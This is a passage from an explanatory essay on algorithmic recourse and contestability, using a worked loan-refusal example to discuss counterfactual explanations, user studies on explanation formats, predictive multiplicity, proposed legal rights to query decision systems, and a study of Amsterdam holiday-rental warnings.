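The closest approval under L1 distance is an income of 34, while under L2 distance it combines slightly more income with slightly less debt. All four rows are true counterfactuals, and there are infinitely many others, because the lender approves anyone whose income is at least 30 + 0.4 × debt.

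The closest approval also depends on the units the software uses. If it recorded income in euros but debt in thousands of euros, an extra €4,000 of income would count as a change of 4,000 and clearing the debt as a change of 10, so clearing the debt would be the closest approval. Programmers can put the inputs on a common scale, but the applicant cares about effort, which the file doesn't record. Clearing the debt is easier for her if paying off €1,000 takes less than 40% of the effort of earning an extra €1,000.

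In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) doubt that any one measure of similarity makes sense in every context. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) studied how 41 people judged counterfactual explanations in credit scenarios over two days. Their results support measuring how hard a change is for each person separately.

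Another solution is to offer people a choice of improvement plans. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) describes a refused mortgage applicant with a credit score of 662 who wanted to borrow 90% of a property's value. The software produced five plans for this applicant.

### Why following the advice can fail

Some explanations point to things a person can't change. Huang and Grote give the example of telling a job applicant that being three years younger would have led to an interview. Software can easily rule out changes to age, but other limits vary from person to person. For example, an applicant with children to look after may not be able to work more hours.

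*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking people which inputs they can't change and how hard it would be to change the others. The software then searches for the easiest action that is realistic for that person and would reverse the decision. In computer experiments, ruling out inputs often made the advice much less realistic or less likely to work.

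The loan example shows why. If the applicant can't raise her income, she has to clear her whole debt to get the loan. If she can pay off only 8 of the 10, her score will be 15 − 0.4 = 14.6. No advice can then get her the loan under this rule, but the lender could at least save her from trying by telling her so.

Changing one input can also change another. Budde and colleagues note that savings depend on salary, so advice to raise both may ask for more than necessary. Suppose the refused loan applicant finds a job that pays €4,000 more but has to borrow €5,000 for a car to get there. Her new score is 17 − 3 = 14, and the lender refuses her again even though she reached the income in the letter. Or suppose she gets a raise of €3,000 and uses €2,500 of it to pay off debt. She then scores 16.5 − 1.5 = 15 and gets the loan with an income of €33,000, which is less than the letter asked for. To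 avoid asking for too little or too much, the software needs a model of how one change causes another.

The lender may change its rule before she reapplies. If it retrains its model on newer data and the weight on debt rises from 0.2 to 0.3, an income of 34 with a debt of 10 scores only 14. An income of 36 would still be enough, so she could protect herself by aiming higher than the letter suggests, but she would have to earn another €2,000. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) proves more generally that advice requiring smaller changes is more likely to stop working after an update. In its experiments, advice failed after the model was updated with data from a later period, data from a different location or corrected data.

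*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) shows that advice can even stop working because people follow it. For instance, many applicants might reach an income of 34 by taking a second job for a few months, then quit it and fall behind on their payments. A model retrained on their records would give less weight to income, and the next applicant to reach 34 might not get the loan.

Competition has a similar effect. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) gives an example in which more PhD applicants manage to follow the advice than there are places. The paper takes up a proposal by the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian and the philosopher Mark Alfano that advice should either be permanent or have an expiry date. A lender could write, "If you apply again within 12 months with an income of at least 34 and a debt of no more than 10, we will approve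 the loan." This would commit the lender to a future decision, whereas an ordinary counterfactual explanation describes only what the present model would have done.

An applicant who gets the loan may still be unable to repay it. Someone who just reaches 15 is among the riskiest borrowers the lender accepts. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (2023) shows, mathematically and in experiments, that offering recourse often makes decisions less accurate across the whole population. In lending, some of the extra mistakes would be loans that people can't afford.

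### Ranges work better than exact figures

If a letter gives an applicant a target income of 34 and a target debt of 10, and she reaches an income of 36 but her debt rises to 12, she doesn't know whether she will get the loan. With the range from the earlier example, she would know, because it guarantees her the loan at any income between 35 and 38 combined with any debt between 8 and 12.

VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, tested both formats on 252 American adults recruited through Prolific. A model had refused a series of loan applications based on the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, and the size and length of the loan. Participants saw either exact values or ranges that would have led to approval, presented in a table, in sentences or on number lines, which made six groups.

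Everyone answered 12 questions, four of each kind:

- Which of three changes is most likely to get this application approved?
- Will the system approve this changed application?
- Now that the system has approved a new application, which detail could most easily tip it back into refusal?

The last question matters because someone who reapplies has to keep her figures steady until the lender decides. A large purchase in the meantime could undo her work.

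| Measure | Exact values | Ranges | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (of 12) | 5.46 | 9.24 | 0.47 |
| Perceived understanding (0 to 25) | 13.49 | 18.33 | 0.20 |
| Confidence (0 to 4) | 1.31 | 2.17 | 0.15 |

Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in a score that the format accounts for, excluding variation due to the experiment's other factors. VanNostrand and colleagues class all three effects as large. They measured confidence as how often people chose "very likely" over "somewhat likely" when predicting decisions.

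Presentation had no detectable effect on objective or perceived understanding. It did affect how long people took to answer the questions (partial eta squared 0.04), which was about 6.0 minutes with number lines and 8.2 with sentences. Ranges raised confidence when people saw them as numbers or sentences, but not as number lines.

Participants' comments help explain the gap in correct answers. Of the 125 people who saw exact values, 45 described judging whether an application was close to those values. This is a poor guide, because a nearby application can fail while a more distant one passes. Of the 127 who saw ranges, 59 described checking whether the figures fell inside them. This gives a definite answer if all the figures do, but figures outside a range may still be good enough. The loan applicant would pass with an income of 40 and a debt of 10, even though 40 is above the range.

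The test therefore partly measured how much information each format contained. Exact values often couldn't answer a question about an application with different values. That is a weakness for someone who is reapplying, but it doesn't mean that ranges taught people how the model worked. In the house-price experiment by Röber and colleagues, neither format helped people predict the AI's estimates without the explanation in front of them. Participants in VanNostrand and colleagues' test could look at the explanation while they answered, which is closer to the situation of an applicant who can keep her letter.

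### What people do with the advice

An applicant who understands the explanation in her letter still has to choose a plan that suits her life. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) tested this in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* by having people act on explanations instead of rating them.

Participants played career counsellors for students who had failed to get a paid internship. Each student's CV showed four skills, rated from zero to five stars. Participants could choose up to four courses over three semesters, and each course added one star to a skill. They knew that the students were short of money and might lose their homes, so a good plan had to get them the internship as soon as possible. Successful plans earned a bonus of 10 cents if they took one semester, 5 cents for two and 1 cent for three, but every successful plan needed at least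 two semesters.

The explanation was presented as feedback from the hiring manager and took one of four forms. A counterfactual showed star ratings that would have been enough, and another form gave a pair of counterfactuals. Reason codes, which resemble the lists of reasons in American credit refusals, ranked the three most important skills without giving any target. The feature attribution was a bar chart showing how much each skill counted.

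The researchers also varied the course timetable, which was not an input to the hiring model. Students could complete the courses in the counterfactual in two semesters with a convenient timetable, but needed three with an inconvenient one, even though a different combination of courses would have worked in two.

Three experiments each compared reason codes with one of the alternatives. Each had 100 to 102 participants, who saw both. In the table, the second figure in each pair is for reason codes. The semester figures include only plans that won the internship.

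| Alternative to reason codes | Plans that succeeded | Semesters, convenient timetable | Semesters, inconvenient timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% v. 77.2% | 2.00 v. 2.08 | 2.90 v. 2.47 |
| Feature attribution | 81.0% v. 79.2% | 2.09 v. 2.06 | 2.62 v. 2.52 |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% v. 72.3% | 2.00 v. 2.01 | 2.95 v. 2.36 |

People given a single counterfactual did not reliably make more successful plans than people given reason codes, even though the counterfactual described a plan that was certain to work. When the timetable was inconvenient, their successful plans were also much slower. Roughly nine in ten took three semesters, compared with about half of those based on reason codes (effect size 0.61, where 0.5 counts as large). Most people simply followed the counterfactual, whereas people with reason codes more often thought about time and moved on to the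 next skill if the most important one was available too late.

Students with a convenient timetable succeeded slightly faster with a single counterfactual than with reason codes. Based on these figures, reason codes would lead to faster success overall if more than about one in six students had an inconvenient timetable. Upadhyay and colleagues think real applicants are usually like the students with inconvenient timetables, because no model accounts for everything that matters in a person's life, but they don't estimate how many are.

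Feature attributions did not improve results over reason codes, and they led to slightly slower plans when the timetable was inconvenient. Showing people two counterfactuals clearly raised their success rate (effect size 0.51). It also led to faster plans when one of the two fitted the timetable (2.13 semesters against 2.34). When neither fitted, people still tended to follow one of them, and some thought they had no other choice. In that case, the effect on speed was 0.75, the largest in the study.

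People's preferences did not predict these results well. In each experiment, about three quarters of participants preferred the alternative over reason codes, often because it was more specific or easier to read. Some applicants would therefore lose a semester if a single counterfactual were chosen because people like it.

For the loan applicant, reason codes would list "income, then debt". If she can't work more hours, she would know to look at her debt, but not that clearing it would be enough. She would know that if she were given both counterfactuals, the income of 34 and the debt of 0. Lenders may resist giving several counterfactuals because people could use them to work out the rule and game it. Upadhyay and colleagues limited themselves to two for this reason. In this very simple case, two are enough to recover the approval rule, 30 + 0.4 × debt, because anyone who knows that the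 rule only adds and subtracts could draw a line through the two points. A realistic model would take many more.

Their participants had a few cents at stake and were not the people who had been refused. The hiring model was a simple weighted sum, and the researchers designed the inconvenient timetable to make the counterfactual slow to follow. They reply that the experiments only need to show that counterfactuals can lead people astray, and that real life is more complicated than their task. That reply seems enough to support the warning about counterfactuals, but the experiments don't establish that reason codes would work well for a loan.

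The best evidence of how people actually behave concerns credit scores, which are simpler than explanations. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, by Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, reports a field experiment with more than 400,000 US student-loan borrowers. Some received messages saying they could look up their FICO score, a widely used credit score. The messages reduced late payments and raised scores. These borrowers had not recently been refused anything, and a score isn't an explanation of a decision, but the experiment suggests that personal information about credit can change what people do as well as what they think.

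### Should the applicant have to change?

Freiesleben and colleagues point out that recourse treats the refusal as correct, which doesn't help an applicant whose file is out of date. Huang and Grote add that recourse leaves the applicant to make the changes, which is misleading when the decision itself is morally wrong. Budde and colleagues worry that advice can present social obstacles as personal failings. They quote Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's concern that disadvantaged people may need recourse most often yet "have the least bandwidth" to pursue it, in time, energy, money and social connections. For example, an applicant without savings may need years to clear a debt that someone with savings could clear next week.

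The lender also decides which of the many true counterfactuals to send. Huang and Grote discuss "explanation hacking", a term from Sullivan and Kasirzadeh for choosing explanations that serve the decision-maker's interests. For example, a lender could hide a mistaken debt figure by mentioning only the income of 34. Advice also steers people's financial and educational choices, which may be paternalistic even when well meant.

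The reply is that many people who are refused care more about getting a better result next time than about disputing the decision. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that people need to know how to avoid an unfavorable decision so they can plan their lives. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (also discussed by Huang and Grote) think that good advice gives people real options, as long as it is varied enough and they can act on it. Both arguments apply even when the original decision was correct. A person who can't afford a loan today has nothing to contest, but may still want to know what would have to change for them to get one.

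Some evidence suggests that people value this kind of help. *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?* (2022) reports a survey in which 71% of respondents had received no explanation. Silence and generic replies frustrated applicants, and one called the generic replies "completely useless, no tailored communication". Langer and Valera's participants rated advice slightly above a reason alone. In the laboratory test that INSEAD Knowledge describes, people who could try again were more satisfied when they learned where they had gone wrong.

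Other evidence is less favourable. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021), 960 people chose between explanations of imaginary loan decisions. When the bank had approved the loan, people preferred a ranking of the important factors to a counterfactual. When it had refused, counterfactuals were more popular than after an approval, but people had no clear preference for either type.

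Participants in these studies weren't asked to choose between advice and a chance to dispute the decision, so the results can't show which people want more. Some people who receive advice also question the decision behind it. In VanNostrand and colleagues' experiment, 69 of the 252 participants wanted to know why the system had picked particular values, especially when the advice seemed backwards, such as being told to request a larger loan to get approved. One participant found the explanation clear but added that "WHY those criteria are valid does not make sense".

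A letter can help an applicant both contest the decision and get a better result next time, though usually not with the same counterfactual. Advice has to focus on things she can change, while a counterfactual that exposes discrimination usually involves a fixed trait such as her race. The letter should ask her to check the figures before it gives advice, since checking the debt takes a minute and earning more may take a year.

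## Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

An explanation usually can't show by itself that a decision was wrong. It can help a refused loan applicant find a mistake, but she nearly always needs other evidence to prove it, such as a bank statement or a document that the lender never saw. The main exception is an explanation that reveals the decision depended on something the lender had no right to consider, such as her race.

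### The case for explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, made the best-known case that explanations help people contest decisions. The GDPR lets people have inaccurate data corrected. But as Wachter and colleagues read the law, a company didn't have to tell people which data had influenced a decision, so they might have to check tens of thousands of entries to find an error. A counterfactual explanation narrows the search. If a lender tells an applicant that a higher income would have got her the loan, she knows that her income counted and can check whether the lender recorded it correctly, without knowing how the model turned it into a score.

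Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several counterfactuals, but acknowledged that these don't provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a system for racial bias. They also acknowledged that an explanation makes little practical difference if the company responds to a challenge by having a person decide again without considering the algorithm's result.

An applicant can challenge a decision by correcting the data, but she may also object to the rule itself. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) examines how an explanation could help her do that. It distinguishes inscrutable models, which are too complex to follow, from nonintuitive ones, which people can follow but which rely on patterns that make no obvious sense. Explanation methods mostly address inscrutability. An applicant with a clear description of the rule still has to judge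 whether it is reasonable, and people usually do this by intuition. For example, if she learned that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances, she would probably conclude that something was wrong with the model.

Selbst and Barocas think intuition can identify obviously good and obviously bad rules. But machine learning is valuable partly because it finds real patterns that nobody expected, so a strange pattern isn't necessarily wrong. They therefore want developers to document how they built a model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under.

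### What makes a decision wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues examined what a conflict between an explanation and someone's intuition proves. Their paper won a best-paper award at a conference on AI, ethics and society, according to MCML, Freiesleben's research centre in Munich (*Best Paper Award at AIES 2026 for Work on Algorithmic Contestability*, 2026).

They start with two standards of correctness, both based on the lender's aims. A decision is normatively correct if it matches the fact the lender cares about, which is whether the applicant would repay. A refusal is therefore normatively correct if the applicant would not have repaid.

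Nobody can observe this in advance, so the lender has to work with probabilities and accept some mistakes. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with features x repays, and let τ be the probability that the lender requires. The epistemically correct decision, meaning the one that the features support, is:

approve if p(x) > τ, and otherwise refuse

The lender doesn't know p, and it may be wrong about x. It has only a model's estimate, p̂, and the figures on file, x̃. Its actual decision is:

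approve if p̂(x̃) > τ, and otherwise refuse

Suppose the lender requires an 80% chance of repayment, and people with the applicant's true figures repay 90% of the time. Refusing her is epistemically incorrect. If she would have lost her job and defaulted, the refusal is still normatively correct, but only by luck.

A decision that is incorrect in either sense is contestable in that sense. Freiesleben and colleagues add two weaker levels, which concern hypothetical applicants whose figures are close to hers.

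| Level, strongest first | What it means for a refused applicant | What can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would have repaid | Overruling evidence |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true features support approval | Incorrect feature values, predictive multiplicity |
| Somewhere contestability | The system decides some similar case wrongly | Counterfactuals or Anchors, combined with a sound intuition |
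| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for some similar case, perhaps by too little to change the decision | LIME, combined with a sound intuition |

Suppose an applicant's file is accurate but the model wrongly refuses her. The model is then wrong about at least one case in the group near hers (somewhere contestability), because that group includes her own case. Its estimate for her must also be wrong. But neither a mistake in a nearby case nor a wrong estimate for her proves that her refusal was wrong. Almost every model is wrong about someone, so a mistake about a similar applicant is a poor reason to reverse her refusal.

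### Why a strange explanation isn't proof

Freiesleben and colleagues pair three types of explanation with three common intuitions. They assume that each intuition is true and work out what follows when an explanation conflicts with it.

Intuitively, similar applicants should get the same decision. A counterfactual explanation describes a similar applicant who would have got a different one. The researchers trained a model on 800 of 1,000 German credit records, kept the rest for testing, and looked for the refusal that the smallest change would reverse. The model refused someone who had asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. If both requests deserve the same decision, the model is wrong about one of them, but the mistake could be approving the larger request.

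In a simple case adapted from the paper, one number between 0 and 1 describes each applicant and is also her true chance of repaying. The lender requires a chance above 0.5, but its faulty model doubles every number below 0.5. The lender therefore refuses an applicant at 0.2, whose estimate is 0.4, and approves one at 0.26, whose estimate is 0.52. It should refuse both. Telling the first applicant that she would have been approved at 0.26 exposes the model's mistake, but it doesn't help her, because her refusal was correct.

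Similar applicants may also deserve different answers, because any cut-off separates some people who are almost alike. If two applicants each have a debt of 10, the loan rule refuses the one with an income of 33.9 and approves the one with an income of 34.

The German example shows the logic, but it doesn't show how often real lenders make such mistakes. The researchers deliberately let the model grow too complex, and it got only 68% of test cases right. Approving everyone would have got about 70% right.

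Another intuition is that some inputs should push the result only one way. LIME shows which way each input pushes the result for applications like the one in question. It makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs them through the model and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. For the loan rule, it would find weights of +0.5 for income and −0.2 for debt. For the German applicant, the weight on the amount requested was positive, so asking for more money seemed to make her a better risk.

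Now suppose LIME finds a positive weight on debt for a more complicated loan model, and the applicant is right that more debt never makes repayment more likely. If the weighted sum fits the model closely enough, some of the model's estimates near her case must be wrong. But hers may not be:

| Debt | Model's estimate of repayment | True chance of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70% | 74% |
| 10 (the applicant) | 72% | 72% |

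The model is wrong about the person with a debt of 8 and exactly right about her. If the lender requires 80%, it should refuse both.

The weight may not describe the model reliably. Wachter and colleagues show that LIME can produce weights with opposite signs for the same input, depending on how widely the software varies the application. An applicant who receives one surprising weight can't tell whether it reflects the model or the software's setting.

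The remaining intuition is that certain facts are enough to settle a case. Anchors, like those Alufaisan and colleagues tested, are short rules such as "an income of 30 or less and any debt leads to refusal". The model makes the same decision on nearly all similar applications that fit the rule. The applicant might believe a competing rule, such as "anyone with an income of at least 28 and a debt of at most 10 can afford this loan". If her rule is true and enough people fit both rules, the model must be refusing some of them wrongly.

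The argument that explanations reveal only an error somewhere nearby is weaker here. The applicant, with an income of 30 and a debt of 10, fits her own rule, so if the rule is true, refusing her was wrong. This doesn't happen in the paper's counterexample because the applicant there falls outside the competing rule. But the anchor adds little to her case, since her rule and the refusal already conflict. Her main difficulty is proving the rule, because few rules about credit have no exceptions. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that even a very high salary may not justify a loan if someone also has large debts.

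### A wrong figure in the file

The paper then identifies three kinds of evidence that should, by a lender's own standards, lead it to reverse a decision. The simplest is an incorrect feature value. Suppose the debt of 10 in the applicant's file belongs to someone else with the same name, and she owes nothing. Her true score is 15, so she qualifies under the lender's rule.

To prove this, she needs a document showing that she has no debt and the result of running the rule with the correct figure. A lender that accepts both can't defend the refusal without questioning its own model. The document alone isn't enough because correcting a mistake doesn't always change the decision. If she really owed 4, she would score 15 − 0.8 = 14.2 and the refusal would stand. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend that people see the data used about them and have "what-if" access, so they can run a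 limited number of altered applications through the model.

A counterfactual explanation can supply half of this proof. "With a debt of 0, you would have been approved" is the test result she needs, and together with a bank statement showing that she had no debt, it can justify reversing the decision. If she has only her intuition to combine with it, the counterfactual shows only that there is an error somewhere. The original case for counterfactuals is therefore stronger than the paper's conclusions about them suggest.

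However, the wrong counterfactual, such as "an income of 34", would not reveal the mistake. Huang and Grote point out that data errors tend to be random, so no method of choosing counterfactuals will reliably find them. They think it is easier and safer for a bank to show applicants their records and ask whether the records are correct.

### Evidence the lender never considered

A refusal can also be wrong even when every figure is accurate. Suppose the applicant really has an income of 30 and a debt of 10, but has signed a contract for a job that will pay 36. The loan rule has no input for future income, so 13 is the correct score given what the lender knew. If the lender counted the new salary, the applicant would score 18 − 2 = 16.

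Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence. They argue that it matters because people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap defended this idea, known as the principle of total evidence.

Huang and Grote give the example of a hospital model that predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, because vegan diets often contain too little iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a condition that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The model could be right about 95% of people and still be wrong about him. He could argue this only if he knew why vegan diets can cause fatigue and why his condition makes his case different.

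It is hard to decide how much the new evidence should count. A lender can't just replace 30 with 36, because its model was trained on incomes people already had, and some job offers fall through. The applicant would have to argue that the contract makes her a good enough risk, and Freiesleben and colleagues accept that this often leads to negotiation. Applicants are also more likely to mention a job offer than a warning of redundancy, so a lender has some reason to discount what they volunteer.

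The paper supports using more evidence with a theorem that additional information never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions if the lender knows the true probabilities. As stated, this is true only for a cut-off of 50%. Suppose 200 applicants have identical files, 162 of them (81%) will repay, and the lender requires a probability of repayment above 80%. It approves all 200 and makes 38 wrong decisions. It then learns that 100 of them have signed job contracts. Of these, 84 will repay, compared with 78 of the others. The lender now approves only the applicants with contracts, so it wrongly approves 16 people and wrongly rejects 78, for a total of 94 wrong decisions.

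The theorem holds if mistakes are weighted by how bad they are instead of simply counted. An 80% cut-off makes sense for a lender that considers a default four times as bad as refusing someone who would have repaid. With that weighting, the total falls from 4 × 38 = 152 to 4 × 16 + 78 = 142. More evidence improves the lender's decisions by the lender's own standards, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the number of people wrongly refused.

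### Equally good models that disagree

Now suppose that the file is accurate and the applicant has nothing to add. The lender might still have used a different model:

alternative score = 0.4 × income − 0.1 × debt + 4

This gives her 12 − 1 + 4 = 15, so she gets the loan. If the alternative model is as accurate as the lender's, she was refused only because of which model the lender happened to choose.

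Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally well-supported models decide the same case differently. It happens because developers make many choices that the data don't settle, including arbitrary ones such as the random numbers used in training.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose that lenders measure multiplicity by training many models through the same process, varying only such choices, and tell each applicant how the models split. Suppose 60 of 100 models refuse an applicant and 40 approve her. At least 40% of the models are wrong about her, because 40 are wrong if refusal is correct and 60 are wrong if approval is correct. They treat this 40% as a minimum for the probability that the decision is epistemically incorrect.

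The models have to be sampled at random, without regard to the applicant's figures. Otherwise, she could search for a model that happened to approve her, or the lender could leave such models out. The single alternative above would therefore not prove her case.

Even with a proper sample, a lender could reasonably deny that it must approve her. The 40% is the minimum probability that a randomly chosen model would get her case wrong, not the probability that her refusal is wrong. If refusal is correct, the 40 models that approve her are wrong. This minimum can never exceed 50%, so it can't show that the refusal is more likely wrong than right. If a 60–40 split were enough to overturn refusals, it would seem to count equally against approvals, yet hardly anyone would want lenders to withdraw loans for this reason.

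Equally accurate models may not be equally good for the lender, either. The alternative above approves everyone the lender's model approves, plus some others. If both models make the same number of mistakes, exactly half of those extra people repay. A lender that requires an 80% chance of repayment has good reason to refuse them as a group. The paper's definition partly deals with this, because it includes only models that the lender's selection process could have produced. If that process takes the cost of defaults into account, the alternative might not qualify.

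Huang and Grote distinguish information strong enough to trigger a review from information strong enough to overturn a decision. A wide split between models seems to be the first kind. It is a good reason for someone to look at the case again and ask for more evidence, such as a job contract, but it doesn't settle what they should decide.

### When the lender's standards are the problem

All three kinds of evidence rely on the lender's own standards, so the lender can't easily dismiss them, but they don't challenge the standards themselves. Suppose that women in a lender's past data repaid less often because employers had underpaid them. A model that gives women lower scores might estimate their chances of repaying accurately. Refusing a woman on that basis could be epistemically correct, so she would have no epistemic grounds to contest it.

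Freiesleben and colleagues recognise that data can reflect discrimination and that people may also contest decisions on ethical grounds, but they leave those grounds to research on fairness. They assume that the two sides want the same thing, as when an applicant who will repay a loan applies to a lender looking for such people. They leave open who should provide the evidence and who should mediate when interests conflict.

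An explanation can best show by itself that a decision was wrong when the decision was discriminatory. Huang and Grote argue that being told "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough for an applicant to demand that the employer revoke its decision. Her objection is that race made any difference at all, so she doesn't have to show that it was the main reason for her rejection or that she would have been good at the job.

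This is consistent with the theorem about counterfactuals, which concerns whether a decision was accurate. The German applicant's counterfactual exposed a possible mistake about repayment, but the mistake could have been in someone else's case. A counterfactual about race, by contrast, exposes a rule that the employer should not have applied to anyone.

Other discrimination cases require more than a counterfactual. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, whose results on personality tests counted against him when he applied for low-skilled service jobs. He would need to know that a better result would have got him an interview, and to show that his bipolar disorder had lowered the result and that the disorder didn't make him worse at the work. Reports from his earlier jobs supported this last point, but another applicant with the same test result might have no such reports.

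Applicants also have to find the counterfactual that would reveal discrimination. A hiring system might still reject a Black woman if only her race or only her gender were different, but accept her if both were. To rule out discrimination, someone has to test every combination of protected characteristics. Even if each characteristic has only one alternative, there are 7 combinations for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten. An employer has little incentive to run all these tests and report the damaging results.

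Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people choose a limited number of their own queries. The limit is needed because someone with enough answers could copy the model or infer private information. Many people wouldn't know what to ask, so the paper also recommends case workers with legal, statistical and specialist knowledge. This gives up much of the original appeal of counterfactuals, that they were cheap and anyone could use them.

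### A right to test the system

Stewart proposes a legal right to make such queries, called counterfactual interrogation. After an adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the system and could submit up to 50 altered applications. The organisation would have to test the version that made the decision. If it hadn't kept that version, the presumption would favour the person challenging the decision.

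In Stewart's worked example, Maria, who is 58, applies for an engineering job and scores 0.42 when she needs 0.60. Changing only her graduation year, from 1991 to 2011, raises her score to 0.71. Changing only her older technical terms to newer ones raises it from 0.42 to 0.69, and changing only her name, from Maria Gonzalez to Michael Gordon, raises it to 0.58. The employer must then explain why these differences should matter.

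Grounds for appeal would include a change that reverses the result, a shift of more than 15 percentile points, a smaller shift for someone close to the cut-off, or at least three changes that fit a known pattern of discrimination. None of these would automatically overturn the decision, because the employer might have a good explanation. For instance, newer technical terms could reflect skills that the job requires.

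The proposal would also help with wrong figures, since an applicant could test the effect of correcting her debt figure. It would do less for someone with a signed job contract, because she can't vary an input that the system doesn't have. It also wouldn't reveal predictive multiplicity, because that requires comparing the system's model with others.

Stewart argues that 50 queries are too few to reconstruct a complex system. This is plausible, but 50 queries could reveal any plain weighted sum of up to 49 inputs. The applicant could work out the whole loan rule with two. If her score rises from 13 to 13.5 with 1 more in income and falls to 12.8 with 1 more in debt, she knows the weights are 0.5 and −0.2. An organisation could also cheat by making its system behave differently during tests, as carmakers did with emissions. Stewart suggests unannounced audits and penalties to prevent this.

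Cost is another objection, though perhaps not a decisive one. Stewart estimates that Americans file about 8 million credit-report disputes a year, or 4 for every 100 people with active credit, and that each costs $5–10 to handle. If people used a right to test about as often, most refusals would not lead to a query.

Stewart's collection of 168 legal cases also provides a rough test of whether better explanations help people win. In finished cases where challengers had evidence about the system, they won 94% of the time whether they had a detailed explanation or none. The four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no such evidence all lost.

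The coding may exaggerate the importance of evidence. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims were general. People with specific claims probably have stronger cases anyway, so some cases recorded as having access may have succeeded for other reasons.

Evidence can also be useless if the law doesn't recognise the complaint. The collection includes six American lawsuits against online platforms, among them *Gonzalez v. Google* and *Force v. Facebook*. All six failed, although Stewart records full access to evidence about the algorithms in each. Stewart attributes the failures to Section 230, a law that protects platforms from liability for content posted by their users.

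These cases are weaker support than they seem. The Supreme Court decided one of them, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, under the Anti-Terrorism Act rather than Section 230. That case and *Gonzalez* reached the Court at the dismissal stage, before the companies had to hand over internal evidence, so "full access" overstates the access involved. The lawsuits also mostly concerned harm linked to what platforms showed or hosted, not decisions about whether someone qualified for something.

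A refused borrower could still face the same legal obstacle. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that European law already gives people some rights to the evidence they need. They read the GDPR's right to express a point of view as covering the submission of a job contract, and its right to an explanation as arguably covering what-if access and information about predictive multiplicity. But a right to see evidence doesn't oblige a lender to act on it. An applicant might learn that 40 of 100 equally good models would have approved her loan and still lose her appeal, because neither the law nor the lender's policy makes that a reason to reconsider.

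## What do people ask for when they want to challenge a decision?

People who imagine challenging an automated decision ask first for a reason they can check, such as the rule they broke and the evidence that they broke it. They also want a person to talk to and help with making their case. Most show little interest in how the system weighed its inputs, which is what a feature attribution describes.

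### A warning letter from the city

In the summer of 2023, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists (*Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, 2025). The study's case was a system Amsterdam had planned for handling reports of illegal holiday rentals. The system would estimate how likely a reported home was to be an illegal rental, and officials would then decide whether to investigate. The city had not put it into use by January 2024.

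Each participant received a fictional letter with their name, address and city's logo. According to the letter, the city had found that they were renting out their home illegally. This was a first warning, and a later penalty could reach €21,750. They had six weeks to object by telephone. They then read an information sheet about the system with a made-up feature attribution, whose two largest entries were "Street code +3.87" and "Anonymous reporter yes/no +2.5".

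All 21 participants wanted to know why the system had flagged them, but the attribution didn't meet that need. One complained that a probability "could be based on a thousand things" and wanted the city to name what they had done wrong. Owners can't move their homes to another street, and a high number for the street isn't evidence that a tourist stayed in a particular flat. The second entry doesn't show whether the report was anonymous.

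Participants wanted the reason first because it would tell them which of three situations they were in:

- They had broken the rules. In that case they would accept the warning if the city justified it and showed its evidence.
- They had rented out the home with a licence, which they could show to the city.
- They had not rented out the home at all. This was the hardest to prove, and only here did some participants start to question the system itself.

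Many also wanted to read the policy behind the decision, to check whether they had really broken it.

A refused loan applicant can ask for some of the same things, but not all. A city could have evidence that an illegal rental happened, such as an advertisement or an inspector's report. A lender is predicting whether the applicant will repay. She has broken no rule, and there can't be evidence of a default that hasn't happened. The nearest equivalents would be the lender's cut-off, the figures it used, where it got them, and how often people with similar figures fail to repay.

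### How AI literacy changed the requests

The researchers recruited 21 people, seven each with low, medium and high AI literacy. Participants' prior knowledge strongly affected what they thought they could use.

| Participants | Information they thought they could use | What they might challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Low AI literacy (7) | Why the system flagged them | Whether the decision was correct, the policy appropriate, the proof sufficient and the use of AI legal |
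| Medium AI literacy (7), or high without experience of AI fairness (5) | The above, plus information about the data | The above, plus bias, discrimination and privacy |
| High AI literacy and experience of AI fairness (2) | The above, plus the feature attribution, the model and its development | The above, plus the weights, the model's robustness and faults in its development |

These are tendencies, and a few people asked for more than others in their group. The feature attribution seemed useful mainly to the two participants who worked on AI fairness. Others with technical backgrounds were often curious about the system but doubted that the details would help them object. Two people are too few to show what experts want, but the other 19 participants' responses give little reason to think that an attribution would help an ordinary owner.

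Technical detail might help the owner's adviser. Several participants would have considered asking a lawyer to interpret the decision, depending on the cost and the size of the penalty, and some with medium AI literacy mentioned asking an AI expert. A letter could serve both the owner and the adviser by giving the reason and the evidence first and the technical details at the end. One participant asked for almost exactly this structure, starting with a diagram of their own case.

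### Someone to talk to and someone to help

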